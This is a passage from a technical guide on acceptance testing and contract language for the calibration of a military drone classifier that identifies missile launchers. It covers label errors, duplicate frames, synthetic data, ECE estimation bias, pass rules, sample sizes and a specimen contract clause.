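| Key lists 6 launchers as trucks | 0.97 | 188 of 200 | 0.03 | 182 of 200 | 0.06, fails |
| Key lists 6 trucks as launchers | 0.95 | 176 of 200 | 0.07 | 182 of 200 | 0.04, passes |

Label errors that hide a calibration gap are likely when the labels and the classifier share a weakness. An analyst who works from the same hazy image as the classifier may misidentify the same truck, and an analyst who sees the classifier's suggestion first may simply accept it.

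Errors elsewhere in the key can make a classifier fail the requirement to declare a minimum share of launchers. Suppose the 10,000 images contain 120 launchers and the classifier declares 100 of them, or 83 percent. If 3 percent of all entries are wrong, and each wrong entry is equally likely to name any other class, the key will list about 33 other vehicles as launchers and omit about 4 real ones. The measured share will fall to about 65 percent, and the classifier will fail a minimum of 80 percent.

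The best labels come from a source other than the image, such as the team's record of which vehicle stood where on a test range. For other imagery, two analysts can label each picture without seeing the classifier's output, and a third can settle disagreements.

After the test, a vendor will ask for a review of the images where its product's output differs from the key. Reviewing only those would correct the errors in the first row of the table but not those in the second. The team should review all 200 declarations, or at least a random sample of those marked correct under the key.

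Loosening the limit to allow for a poor answer key is the kind of allowance that Ivrissimtzis and colleagues object to, because it mixes up the mistakes a buyer will tolerate with the flaws in the test set. An office that has to use an imperfect key should estimate the key's error rate and report the effect separately.

### Near-duplicate video frames

A drone that films a launcher for ten seconds at 30 frames per second produces 300 images of it. These are not 300 independent tests, because a classifier that mistakes the launcher for a truck in one frame will probably do so in the next.

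Suppose the 200 declarations come from ten vehicles, with 20 frames each, and the classifier is right or wrong on all frames of a given vehicle. Each misclassified vehicle then lowers the share correct by ten percentage points. At a confidence of 0.95 and with a limit of 0.05, a perfectly calibrated classifier would fail about one time in twelve, and one that was right 80 percent of the time would pass more than one time in three. With 200 different vehicles, the chance of either error would be about one in a thousand or less. The pass rule should therefore count vehicles or flights rather than frames.

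Duplicates also undermine independence. If a developer sets aside 20 percent of the frames at random for testing, about 96 percent of those test frames will have an adjacent frame in the developer's data. No image appears in both sets, so the split meets the manual's rule literally, but the developer's data includes almost every test vehicle. The classifier may be confident and correct on those vehicles but overconfident on new ones. The contract should define an "instance" as everything filmed of one vehicle on one flight, and keep the test set's flights, and preferably its vehicles and sites, entirely out of the developer's data.

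The team can then score one frame per pass, using a rule it sets beforehand, such as always taking the middle frame. Scoring one frame won't work if the fielded system forwards a report as soon as any frame reaches 0.90. A truck in view for 300 frames has 300 chances to trigger a false report, so the team has to run the whole video and score each pass as one report.

### What synthetic images may count towards

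The manual allows synthetic images in the independent set if the test plan clearly defines which data are real and which are synthetic. This permission is too broad for a calibration limit, which concerns how often declarations are right on the images a unit will actually receive. Whoever generates the synthetic images decides how many are difficult, and can therefore change the share of declarations that are correct.

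| Purpose | Should synthetic images count? |
|---|---|
| Finding conditions in which the classifier may be overconfident | Yes, as a guide to collecting real images |
| Checking that the software adjusts its outputs to a new base rate | Yes, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on realism |
| Testing warnings outside the stated conditions | Partly, alongside real images |
| Meeting the calibration limit on launcher declarations | No |
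| Reaching the required number of launchers in the test | No |

Realism is hard to establish, according to the 2025 guidebook, because models learn complicated correlations and typically neither developers nor operators know in advance which ones will matter. The guidebook suggests comparing real and synthetic images using principal components analysis, which finds the main ways images in a collection differ. If the two sets give very different results, the generator may be at fault. Similar results are weaker evidence, because the classifier may rely on a detail too small to show up in the main components.

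A better check for this purpose is to measure the calibration gap on real and synthetic images of the same conditions. If the two gaps agree in several conditions, the office has some reason to trust synthetic results in similar conditions, though it should still report those results separately. The vendor must not have trained the classifier on images from the same generator, or the classifier may have learned the generator's quirks.

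The contract also has to define "synthetic". The guidebook treats data as real if developers derive them directly from real data, for example by transforming them, but it also says that synthetic data might include manipulated real images. A real photograph run through the drone's own compression software should count as real, but an image of a real launcher pasted into a different landscape should count as synthetic, because someone chose the background, the lighting and how much of the launcher to hide.

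## Sample size and the pass rule

An acceptance test shows how a classifier did on one set of images, but the buyer needs to know how it will do on others. Suppose the launcher declarations have a mean confidence of 0.95 and are right 88 percent of the time in the long run, so their true overconfidence is 0.07. In a test with 200 declarations, the measured overconfidence will still be 0.05 or less about 23 percent of the time.

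Chance can raise or lower this signed gap, but it mostly raises expected calibration error (ECE), which hurts vendors with good products.

### What a perfectly calibrated classifier scores by chance

Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier labels 1,000 images and gets about 80 percent of them right. The tester then sorts the labels by confidence into 15 bins of about 67 each.

1. In each bin, the share correct differs from the mean confidence by chance. The standard deviation of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 67) = 0.049.
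2. ECE drops the signs, so only the size of the difference counts. For a bell curve, the average size is 0.80 standard deviations, or 0.039.
3. The same is true of all 15 bins, so their average is also about 0.039.

In general:

> ECE by chance ≈ 0.80 × √(bins × share correct × share wrong ÷ images)

An exact binomial calculation for a bin of 67 also gives 0.039. If the confidences are spread evenly from 0.6 to 1 instead of all being close to 0.8, the figure is 0.036. Chatterjee and Barber show a matching result for squared ECE, which averages about the number of bins divided by six times the number of images when a perfectly calibrated classifier's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 15 bins and 1,000 images, that is 0.0025, the square of 0.05.

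With a limit of 0.05, the perfect classifier would fail about 8 percent of tests on 1,000 images. On 500 images its average score would be 0.055, and it would fail about two times in three. On 10,000 images its average score would be 0.012.

Sampling noise inflates the score less as the true calibration error grows. A classifier overconfident by 0.10 in every bin would score about 0.101 on the 1,000 images, because the noise rarely reverses the sign of a gap that large. One overconfident by 0.03 would score 0.046, which is hard to tell from the perfectly calibrated classifier's 0.039. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in simulations based on real image classifiers, where the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models.

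They recommend two corrections. One subtracts from each bin's squared gap the amount that chance alone would produce. The other uses bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, and keeps adding bins as long as the share of correct predictions rises from each bin to the next. The first did better on perfectly calibrated models and the second on miscalibrated ones. The choice of measure can also affect engineering decisions. For ten image classifiers, the researchers checked which of three recalibration methods scored best under each measure. The best method under the usual ECE matched the one under their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers, compared with seven for the measure with the growing number of bins.

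Adding images reduces the bias in measured ECE only slowly. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) show in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* that the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of images, and that the total bias shrinks at the same rate, so halving the bias takes about eight times as many images. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) give a margin of error for squared ECE in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, but for a miscalibrated model their estimate still has some bias, which shrinks as the number of bins grows.

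### Why no formula works for every classifier

The corrections all rely on some assumption about how calibration varies with confidence, and an example with two classifiers shows why. Both report confidences close to 0.50, with so many decimals that no two images share the same value. In the first, each label has a one-half probability of being correct, so the classifier is calibrated. In the second, the exact confidence determines whether a label is right, but with no discernible pattern. For example, labels are always right at 0.500137 and always wrong at 0.500138. The second classifier's squared ECE is 0.25.

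A tester who sees each confidence only once finds about half the labels correct in both cases and can't tell the classifiers apart. Any formula therefore gives the same answer for both on average, so it is off by at least 0.125 for one of them. Chatterjee and Barber state more generally that, for a classifier whose outputs cover a range around c, the average estimate of squared ECE can be wrong by at least c(1 − c) ÷ 2, however many images the tester has.

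No vendor is likely to deliver the second classifier, so it is reasonable to rule it out by assumption. In *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) assume a limit on how much the share correct can rise and fall as confidence increases. If the share only rises, the condition holds automatically. They can then calculate an upper bound on ECE, which is what a buyer needs. The method fits a step-shaped curve of share correct against confidence on part of the test data, measures the average distance between confidence and the curve on the rest, and adds allowances for the error in each step.

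Those allowances are large. With 10,000 images split evenly, 95 percent certainty and a fitted curve that rises by 0.5 in total, one of them alone is about 0.056, so this method could not show that even a perfectly calibrated classifier meets a limit of 0.05. A second method gives tighter bounds without any assumption about the original classifier, but it adds a small random amount to every confidence. The vehicle system might then forward an image with confidence near 0.90 on one run and hold it back on the next.

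The limit on overconfidence among declarations doesn't have this problem.

### rankECE

Two measures from 2026 estimate calibration error without bins. One is rankECE, the measure from Chatterjee and Barber that multiplies neighbouring errors. If an output's error is its outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) minus its confidence, then:

> rankECE = (1/n) × Σ (error of an output × error of the next output)

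The average rankECE is below the true squared ECE by at most (V + 1) ÷ n, where n is the number of outputs and V is the total up-and-down movement of the calibration gap as confidence rises. If the gap jumps between +0.2 and −0.2 through 100 cycles, the squared ECE is 0.04, and rankECE averages at least 0.032 with 10,000 outputs. With ten wide bins, the positive and negative gaps largely cancel within each bin, so the squared binned ECE is at most 0.004 before sampling noise adds to it.

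The researchers also tried both measures on four models that predict whether product reviews are positive. rankECE came closer to the reference value, which they calculated from 50,000 reviews. Binned ECE with one bin for every 20 reviews stayed too high.

The guarantee for a single test is weaker. With 10,000 outputs, the measured value is within 0.031 of its average at least 95 percent of the time. Because rankECE is on a squared scale, that margin is as large as the value a constant gap of 0.17 would produce.

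rankECE also provides a test for perfect calibration. The tester calculates:

> √n × rankECE ÷ √(average of [confidence × (1 − confidence)]²)

A result above 1.645 is evidence of miscalibration, with a false alarm about 5 percent of the time in large samples. For 200 declarations with confidences near 0.95, that threshold corresponds to a rankECE of 0.0055. If every confidence is too high by 0.05, rankECE averages 0.0025, and the test detects the fault about one time in three. Counting wrong declarations would detect it about 86 percent of the time. rankECE is therefore better suited to finding errors that cancel out than to enforcing the limit on declarations.

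### V-ECE

*V-ECE* uses a second model to find the direction of the errors.

1. The tester splits the outputs into five parts.
2. On four of them, the tester fits a correction that estimates from an output's confidence how often such outputs are right.
3. For each output in the fifth part, the tester notes whether the correction would lower or raise the confidence. If it would lower it, the tester records confidence minus outcome. If it would raise it, the tester records outcome minus confidence.
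4. The tester repeats this with each part in turn and averages all the recorded values.

In the earlier example, all 150 declarations at 0.99 are correct, as are 38 of the 50 at 0.91. If the correction has the right direction for both groups, the first contributes 150 × 0.01 = 1.5 and the second contributes 45.5 − 38 = 7.5. V-ECE is then 9 ÷ 200 = 0.045, while the signed gap is 0.03.

If the correction gets a direction wrong, the estimate falls. The average result therefore can't exceed the true ECE, apart from a small effect when the tester replaces negative results with zero. The paper also proves that no estimator of ECE is unbiased for every classifier, even when the classifier gives the same confidence to every input.

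In a benchmark of 176 yes-or-no classifiers with known calibration errors, most estimators that used the same data for fitting and scoring overestimated the error in 69 to 98 percent of tests. Versions of V-ECE overestimated it in 13 to 34 percent. The recommended version's estimate was typically 84 percent of the true error.

Both measures tend to underestimate calibration error, so a high result is good evidence against a product, while a low result is weaker evidence for it. If a measure recovers 84 percent of the true error, a classifier with a true ECE of 0.058 would score about 0.049 and meet a limit of 0.05. The vendor has less reason to complain about V-ECE than about binned ECE, but the buyer gets no upper bound on the true error.

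### Three pass rules

A pass rule has to balance two risks. The buyer's risk is the chance of accepting a system that misses the limit. The seller's risk is the chance of rejecting a system that is good enough. Suppose again that declarations have a mean confidence of 0.95 and the limit on overconfidence is 0.05, so they should be right at least 90 percent of the time. A contract could use any of these rules:

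- **Point estimate.** The system passes if the measured overconfidence is no more than 0.05.
- **Upper bound.** The system passes if even the upper end of the margin of error is below 0.05. Statisticians call this end a confidence bound, which has nothing to do with the classifier's confidence.
- **No detected error.** The system passes unless the test finds statistically significant overconfidence.

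For the upper-bound rule, the tester finds the largest number of errors at which a system that is right exactly 90 percent of the time would pass no more than 5 percent of the time. With 200 declarations, the limit is 12 errors. The table shows how often a good system and a bad one would pass, based on the exact binomial distribution and a 5 percent significance level for both statistical rules.

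| Rule | 20 declarations: 95% right | 20 declarations: 85% right | 200 declarations: 95% right | 200 declarations: 85% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 92% | 40% | 99.9% | 3% |
| Upper bound | 0% | 0% | 80% | Under 0.1% |
| No detected error | 98% | 65% | 96% | 0.1% |

Under the point-estimate rule, a system right at the limit passes about half the time, and a larger test doesn't change that. With 200 declarations, it passes 56 percent of the time.

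Small tests are easier to pass under the no-detected-error rule because they detect very little. With only two declarations, both would have to be wrong to count as significant evidence, so the classifier that is right on 55 percent of its declarations would pass about 80 percent of the time. The rule therefore gives vendors a reason to argue for short, inexpensive tests.

Large tests cause the opposite problem. With 2,000 declarations, a system with an overconfidence of 0.02, well within the limit, would fail the same rule about 98 percent of the time. Ciosek and colleagues note that tests of this kind are designed to decide whether a model is perfectly or almost perfectly calibrated, which is a stricter standard than the contract sets.

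Under the upper-bound rule, a vendor with a good product gains from a larger test, and too little data leads to a failure instead of a pass. That makes it the best choice for a limit that protects against false launcher reports. The rule allows only 5 errors in 108 declarations, however, so the "balanced" product that passed earlier with 8 would fail.

But the bound has to be reasonably tight. Rossellini and colleagues propose a similar rule for Cutoff Calibration Error, but their margin is so wide that no product could meet a limit of 0.05 with fewer than about 200,000 test images.

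### How many declarations a test needs

The office has to choose four numbers: the share correct it must rule out, the share it expects from a good system, and the two risks. Here they are 90 percent, 95 percent, a buyer's risk of 5 percent and a seller's risk of 20 percent. The usual approximation is:

> n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 184

1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the two risks. The exact binomial distribution gives a slightly smaller sample of 179 declarations, with no more than 11 errors.

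| Declarations | Errors allowed | Chance that a system right 90% of the time passes | Chance that a system right 95% of the time passes | Images needed if 2% yield declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 1,450 |
| 103 | 5 | 4.8% | 59% | 5,150 |
| 179 | 11 | 4.9% | 81% | 8,950 |
| 239 | 16 | 5.0% | 91% | 11,950 |

Adding a few declarations can lower the good system's chance of passing, because errors come in whole numbers. The rule still allows only 11 errors in 185 declarations, so that chance falls to 78 percent. The contract should therefore state the number of declarations and the number of errors allowed, so nobody has to calculate them after the test.

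The number of declarations will also vary by chance. A set of 8,950 images would produce fewer than 179 declarations about half the time. With 10,000 images, the tester would get at least 179 about 94 percent of the time, so the test in the running example is about the right size for a single condition cell. If there are more declarations than planned, the tester should score a random 179 of them, chosen before anyone sees the results.

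A test of only 29 declarations with no errors allowed protects the buyer as well as the larger tests do, but it rejects the good system 77 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, a system would have to be right on about 99.2 percent of its declarations. The number 29 comes from a formula given by Ivrissimtzis and colleagues, ln(1 − certainty) ÷ ln(1 − error rate), which here is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.90) = 28.4, rounded up. The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every image, so the researchers treat it as a rule of thumb.

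One advantage of a zero-error test is that adding an image can never make it easier to pass, whereas a vendor can improve its result on a percentage test by adding easy images.

The required test size depends heavily on how much better the product is than the limit. If a good system is right 93 percent of the time instead of 95 percent, the approximation gives about 560 declarations, or 28,000 images. A vendor that expects its product to be close to the limit would benefit from a large test or from improving the product.

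The minimum share of launchers declared also needs a pass rule. With the same two risks, the tester needs about 83 launchers to show that a system with a true declaration rate of 90 percent declares more than 80 percent. With the 120 launchers in the running example, the system would have to declare at least 104, or 87 percent. If the good system has an 80 percent chance of meeting each requirement and the results are independent, it has only a 64 percent chance of meeting both.

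### Many condition cells

If a product must pass in every cell, the buyer's risk needs no correction for the number of cells. A system that is bad in one cell has at most a 5 percent chance of passing there, so it has at most a 5 percent chance of being accepted. The seller's risk, however, grows with the number of cells. A good system with an 80 percent chance of passing each cell would pass all four cells 41 percent of the time, and all ten only 11 percent of the time.

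To restore the overall chance of passing to 80 percent, the system needs about a 95 percent chance in each of four cells, or 98 percent in each of ten. By the approximation above, that takes about 285 declarations per cell with four cells and 350 with ten. At a 2 percent yield, the ten-cell test would need about 175,000 images.

The buyer does need a correction if it approves cells one at a time, for instance by allowing automatic forwarding wherever the system passes. If a system is right only 90 percent of the time in all ten cells, the chance of wrongly approving at least one is about 40 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent buyer's risk by the number of cells, so each cell has a risk of 0.5 percent and needs about 366 declarations.

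Under the no-detected-error rule, the same correction hurts the buyer, because requiring stronger evidence of error in each cell makes it easier for a poorly calibrated product to pass. The vendor would reasonably ask for it anyway, since without it a perfectly calibrated product would fail in at least one of ten cells about 40 percent of the time.

Testing overlapping groups takes far fewer images than testing every combination of conditions, because each declaration counts in several groups. Eight factors of two values each give 256 combinations, or 192 without those that use the colour camera at night. Testing all 192 separately would take about five million images. Testing 16 groups, one for each value of each factor (all declarations in haze, for example), would take about 38,000 if each factor splits the declarations evenly. The number of images needed per group rises only slowly as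 groups are added. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* reports similarly slow growth for training a multicalibrated model, where the known methods need data in proportion to the logarithm of the number of groups.

The pass rule is harder to meet when it applies to each cell separately. In the four-cell example of weather and concealment, only the clear, open cell would pass, with 6 errors in 120 declarations. The hazy, open cell had 3 errors in 40 declarations, and the rule allows none at that sample size. The two concealed cells had 25 and 15 declarations, too few to pass even with no errors.

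### Correlated declarations

All these numbers assume independent declarations. Repeated frames of one vehicle, or several vehicles filmed on the same flight, contain less information. If each vehicle contributes m declarations and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the tester should divide the number of declarations by:

> 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 frames per vehicle and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5. The 200 declarations then count as about 19 independent ones, too few to pass even with no errors. The tester would need about 1,900 declarations, from 94 vehicles, to match 179 independent ones.

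Scoring one frame per pass avoids the problem. If that wastes too much data, the tester can calculate the margin of error by resampling whole flights. A computer draws flights at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the test had, then calculates the overconfidence for that selection. It repeats this several thousand times. The upper bound is the value that 95 percent of the results fall below. The method needs at least a few dozen flights, because a handful is too few to estimate how much flights differ.

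### Testing in stages

A program may want to stop early when a product is clearly good or clearly bad. Stopping early for failure is simple. If the test allows 11 errors in 179 declarations, the tester can stop at the twelfth error without changing either risk, since the product can no longer pass. The classifier that is right on 55 percent of its declarations would typically fail after about 27 declarations, or 1,350 images.

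Stopping early for success is harder, because each check of the data gives a bad system another chance to pass. Suppose the tester applies the upper-bound rule after 50, 100, 150 and 200 declarations and accepts the system the first time it passes. A system that is right 90 percent of the time has less than a 3.5 percent chance of passing any single check, but a nearly 8 percent chance of passing at least one of the four.

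The office can avoid this by dividing the buyer's risk between two stages in advance. In the first stage, it could accept a product that makes no errors in 36 declarations. A system that is right 90 percent of the time would pass this stage 2.3 percent of the time, and one that is right 99 percent of the time would pass about 70 percent of the time. A product that makes an error would go on to a second stage with about 240 new declarations and a buyer's risk of 2.5 percent, which keeps the total buyer's risk below 5 percent.

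Retests also count as stages. If a vendor may try three times, each time on new images and with a buyer's risk of 5 percent, a system at the limit has a 14 percent chance of eventually passing, even if the vendor doesn't improve it between tries.

### When there are too few images

For some cells, such as concealed launchers in haze, a program may never collect 179 declarations. Filming more launchers produces more declarations, but reweighting the results to match the field offsets part of the gain.

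The office can widen the limit to 0.10, which requires the declarations to be right more than 85 percent of the time. A test with 59 declarations and no more than 4 errors keeps the buyer's risk below 5 percent, and the good system passes 83 percent of the time. At a 2 percent yield, that takes about 3,000 images instead of 9,000. The unit has to be able to handle the extra false reports that the wider limit permits, or the office has to raise the action threshold in that cell.

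The office can also merge cells. Merging two cells of 90 declarations each gives 180, enough for the original limit. But if the system is right 99 percent of the time in one cell and 89 percent in the other, the merged cell will pass more often than not, even though the second cell misses the limit. Merging makes sense if engineers have reason to expect similar behaviour in both cells, such as day and night with a thermal camera, and the office decides to merge before the test. Merging open and concealed launchers would hide the difference that separate cells are meant to reveal.

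The safest choice is to restrict use in cells without enough evidence by having the system send every launcher label to an analyst, whatever its confidence. This takes analyst time, and some launchers will wait in the queue. It also produces the missing data, if the analysts record what each image shows before seeing the classifier's label. Once the program has 179 independent declarations from such a cell, it can run the test and, if the system passes, turn on automatic forwarding there.

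## Contract terms that make the criterion enforceable

Every part of the criterion has to be in a document the vendor signs, because only the contract binds the vendor. If the contract includes the limit of 0.05 but the pass rule is only in the government's test plan, a vendor whose product fails can argue that it never agreed to the rule.

Reliability clauses are the closest model for a calibration clause. The Department of Defense's *R&M Engineering Contract Language for the Major Capability Acquisition (MCA) Pathway* (2022) gives program offices sample reliability and maintainability (R&M) wording on how often equipment may fail and how quickly crews must be able to repair it. Like calibration, reliability is a statistical property that depends on the conditions of use, and engineers have to translate an operational need into a number that a vendor can control.

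### Where each part goes

In a standard US contract, the specification sets the required numbers and how to verify them. The statement of work lists the vendor's tasks, and the contract data requirements list (CDRL) covers the format and timing of the data the vendor delivers.

| Document | What it would hold for the vehicle classifier |
|---|---|
| Specification: requirements | The definition of a declaration, the limit on overconfidence, the minimum share of launchers declared, the operating conditions |
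| Specification: verification | The type of test images, the calculation, the pass rule |
| Statement of work | Freezing the software before the test, recording all ten probabilities, correcting faults, giving notice of changes |
| CDRL | The format and due date of the output files, version records and data descriptions |
| Inspection and acceptance terms | Who runs the test and where, how many retests the vendor gets, what happens after a failure |
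| Special contract requirements | Data rights, price reductions, events after acceptance that require a new test |
| Government test plan | How the team collects, labels and protects the images |

Under the department's drafting rules, a specification generally doesn't order work, and a CDRL can't include the phrase "the contractor shall". If an office mentions the ten probabilities only in its CDRL, the CDRL describes the file but doesn't oblige the vendor to produce it.

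The reliability guide also rejects requirements that nobody can verify, such as "minimize the number of new tools", and general references to standards. If a calibration clause cites a published method, it should give the exact edition and section.

The office can start asking about calibration before there is a contract. The guide's sample questions for market research cover the conditions of use on which vendors base their reliability predictions. The office could ask a classifier vendor the same question about its calibration results, and also ask how many high-confidence labels those results are based on.

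### Contracts, prototype agreements and licences

Most of these documents come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, which the government is rewriting. According to Redstone GCI's *DoD Issues FAR and DFARS Revolutionary Overhaul Class Deviations*, the Pentagon has been adopting the new text through temporary departures from the old rules, the first effective from 1 February 2026. ASA's *FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) dates the proposed permanent rules to 23 June, with comments due a month later. Drafters should therefore check every clause number they copy from an older contract, and the section letters in the reliability guide, though the content of a calibration criterion doesn't depend on either.

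The type of agreement makes more difference.

| | Standard procurement contract | Prototype agreement | Commercial licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the criterion goes | The documents in the table above | The agreement's definition of success | An addendum to the vendor's terms |
| Main advantage | Standard inspection and data-rights clauses | Both sides can negotiate nearly every term | Quick purchase of an existing product |
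| Main danger | Standard clauses don't mention confidence scores | Anything the parties leave out is missing | The vendor may withhold outputs or change the model without notice |

A prototype agreement, which US law calls an "other transaction", is largely exempt from the FAR. If the government chose the vendor competitively and the vendor completes the prototype successfully, the government can usually award the production contract without another competition. A lot of money therefore depends on how the agreement defines successful completion, and that definition should include a calibration test.

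That test can be easier than the final one. The reliability guide advises setting an interim requirement, not a mature one, when the government will check compliance at the end of developmental testing. For the classifier, the interim limit could be 0.10, which takes about a third as many declarations to demonstrate as the final limit.

The third route, the commercial licence, is becoming hard to avoid. Sheppard Mullin's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Tracker Analysis* notes that the new text keeps the legal preference for commercial products. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) explains that the government often buys these products on the vendor's commercial terms, which can restrict use to particular programs, users or environments. A January 2026 Pentagon memorandum directs offices to put "any lawful use" language into future AI contracts. That language covers how the military may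 use a model, so an office still has to negotiate the right to record every probability, show the results to outside testers and keep using the version that passed.

### A specimen clause

The following clause could replace "The classifier shall have an expected calibration error of no more than 0.05." It assumes that launchers make up 2 percent of the vehicles the unit will see. A real contract would divide the clause's paragraphs among the documents listed earlier.

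> **This is an illustration, not official contract language.**
>
> 1. *Declaration.* A declaration is an output in which "missile launcher" has the highest of the ten class probabilities and that probability, before rounding, is at least 0.90. That probability is the declaration's confidence.
>
> 2. *Overconfidence.* In each critical condition in Annex A, the mean confidence of the declarations shall be no more than 0.05 above the share that are correct. At least 90 percent of the declarations shall be correct.
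>
> 3. *Launchers declared.* In each critical condition, the software shall declare at least 80 percent of the launchers.
>
> 4. *Test images.* For each critical condition, the Government shall use an independent test set of 12,000 real images, one from each pass of a vehicle. Of these, 240 shall show launchers. No vehicle, flight or site in the set shall appear in the contractor's data.
>
> 5. *Software under test.* The contractor shall deliver the software in its final form, including any compression and any rescaling of confidences. The Government shall test it on the hardware that will run it in service.
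>
> 6. *Pass rule.* The software passes in a critical condition if it declares at least 205 of the 240 launchers and if 179 declarations that the Government draws at random contain no more incorrect labels than the schedule allows. The script in Annex B performs the calculation.
>
> 7. *Other conditions.* Wherever the software has not passed, it shall send every launcher label to an analyst.
>
> 8. *Retest.* After a failure, the contractor may correct the software, including by rescaling confidences, and may request one retest in all critical conditions. The Government shall use new images that meet paragraph 4.
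>
> 9. *Second failure.* The Government may reject the software, or accept it with automatic forwarding disabled at the reduced price in Annex C.
>
> 10. *Changes.* The contractor shall give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, the rescaling step, the compression or the image processing. The Government may disable automatic forwarding until the changed software passes a new test or the comparison in Annex D.

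| Schedule: mean confidence of the 179 declarations | Incorrect labels allowed |
|---|---|
| 0.95 or less | 10 |
| Above 0.95, up to 0.96 | 8 |
| Above 0.96, up to 0.97 | 7 |
| Above 0.97, up to 0.98 | 5 |
| Above 0.98, up to 0.99 | 4 |
| Above 0.99 | 3 |

The schedule gets stricter because a product that claims higher confidence must be right more often. Declarations with a mean confidence of 0.99 must be right at least 94 percent of the time to stay within the limit of 0.05. In every row, a product exactly at the limit has at most a 2.6 percent chance of passing.

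The test uses more than the 10,000 images in the running example because those images contained only 120 launchers, too few to produce 179 mostly correct declarations. A product that declares at least 205 launchers always produces enough declarations to score.

| Phrase | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| "the largest of the ten class probabilities" | The vendor reports some other score and calls it confidence |
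| "before rounding" | The parties argue over whether 0.896 counts as 0.90 |
| "the mean confidence of the declarations" | Thousands of routine labels hide a few hundred bad ones |
| "In each critical condition" | Clear-weather results hide failures in haze or under nets |
| "shall exceed … by no more than 0.05" | The unit gets far more false reports than the confidence implies |
| "At least 90 percent … correct" | The vendor caps every confidence at 0.90 to shrink the gap |
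| "at least 80 percent of the launchers" | The software passes by declaring almost nothing |
| "real images" | Whoever generates synthetic images decides how hard the test is |
| "one from each pass" | Hundreds of near-identical frames count as separate evidence |
| "240 shall show launchers" | A test set with too many launchers makes declarations look more reliable than they will be in service |
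| "No vehicle, flight or site" | The software has already learned the test vehicles |
| "in its final form" | The vendor passes with one version and delivers another |
| "draws at random" | The parties choose which declarations count after seeing the results |
| "The script in Annex B" | Each side calculates a different number from the same outputs |
| "send every launcher label to an analyst" | The system forwards reports in conditions nobody has tested |
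| "new images" | The vendor adjusts its confidences to fit the old test |
| "30 days' notice" | An update changes the confidences without anyone checking |

The clause does not set a separate limit for the band just above 0.90. Testing against one would take many more images. An office that can't afford them could at least have the test team report the band's results.

### What the vendor has to hand over

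To run this test and repeat it later, the government needs:

- **Full outputs.** The software must save all ten probabilities, unrounded, for every image, including images it would normally drop. A product that returns only a label and a rounded score isn't enough.
- **The exact version.** A digital fingerprint of the delivered files shows whether the software in service is the software that passed.
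- **The rescaling step.** The vendor should supply the formula, its constants and a description of the data behind them, along with the probabilities before and after rescaling.
- **The metric code.** Both sides should run the Annex B script on a sample file before the test and get the same answer.
- **Access to training data.** The test team needs this mainly to confirm that no test vehicle or flight was in it.

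The Department of Defense manual on operational testing supports most of this list. It directs test organisations to work with the program manager on contract terms that give them access to the developer's training and validation data, trained model and training settings. The access must be detailed enough for them to evaluate the developer's own performance results. The manual doesn't mention the rescaling step by name, so the contract should name it.

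*Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) proposes that the vendor deliver such information under the CDRL as an "AI Development Plan". Nagy, an engineer at a US Navy weapons centre, based the plan on a trial project in which two robots delivered packages. The plan has five parts: a justification for using AI, a report on how the developer built the training data, measurements of that data, a report on readiness for testing, and tables on missing and sparse data.

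The last part includes required success rates, with tolerances, which the developer later compares with actual results. To cover calibration, an office could add columns for the number of launcher declarations, their mean confidence and the share correct. Nagy also recommends that the sponsor and main contractor agree on a dictionary of AI terms, which would be a good place to define "confidence" and "threshold".

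Nagy would set test data aside at random before any developer sees them and, where real data are scarce, might reserve all of them for testing. That protects the test, but for launchers in haze it could leave the vendor with no real data for calibration. The office should probably budget for two data collections, one for calibration and one for testing.

The company that signs the contract may not have made the model. The reliability guide makes the main contractor responsible for passing numerical requirements down to its suppliers, and the contract should do the same for the calibration criterion. Otherwise a reseller can truthfully say that it doesn't know how the model's confidences were rescaled.

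### Retests and payment

Because the schedule allows one retest, it sets the limit at 10 errors instead of the 11 that would suit a single test. At that limit, a product that is right on only 90 percent of its declarations, at a mean confidence of 0.95, has about a 5 percent chance of passing at least one of the two tests. A good product, right 95 percent of the time, would meet the error limit in 72 percent of first tests and in 92 percent of cases with the retest. The arrangement is therefore fairer to good vendors and gives bad ones little extra chance, but the government may need another 12,000 images per condition.

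The vendor may rescale confidences between the tests, because testing on new images will show whether the correction works. Lowering the confidences may, however, make the product miss the 80 percent minimum. The vendor should get only a summary of results for each condition and should use its own images to make corrections.

Charging the vendor for the retest would discourage casual attempts. But a good vendor will need a retest 28 percent of the time through bad luck alone, and will add the expected cost to its bid.

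Under a fixed-price contract, the office can hold back part of the price, say 20 percent, until the software passes. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government generally pays the vendor's allowable costs even if the product fails, so the office has to tie the fee or the award of the next phase to passing. Either way, the incentive should be pass/fail, because a bonus for each further reduction in the calibration gap would reward the vendor for working on the metric instead of the product.

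Under paragraph 9, the government can either pay for a product that failed or get nothing. With forwarding disabled, an overconfident classifier can still sort an analyst's queue, and that may be worth half the price. The parties should agree on the reduced price before the test, when neither knows who will benefit from it.

The vendor's duty to find causes should apply to groups of errors, such as overconfidence on launchers under nets, rather than to each error. The guide's sample wording for reliability contracts requires the vendor to record each failure, find its root cause and develop a correction that satisfies the government. That works for a hardware failure such as a cracked bracket, but a calibrated classifier with a mean confidence of 0.95 is supposed to be wrong 5 percent of the time, and a vendor that corrected the classifier for each error would be training on the test data.

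### Updates and signs of drift

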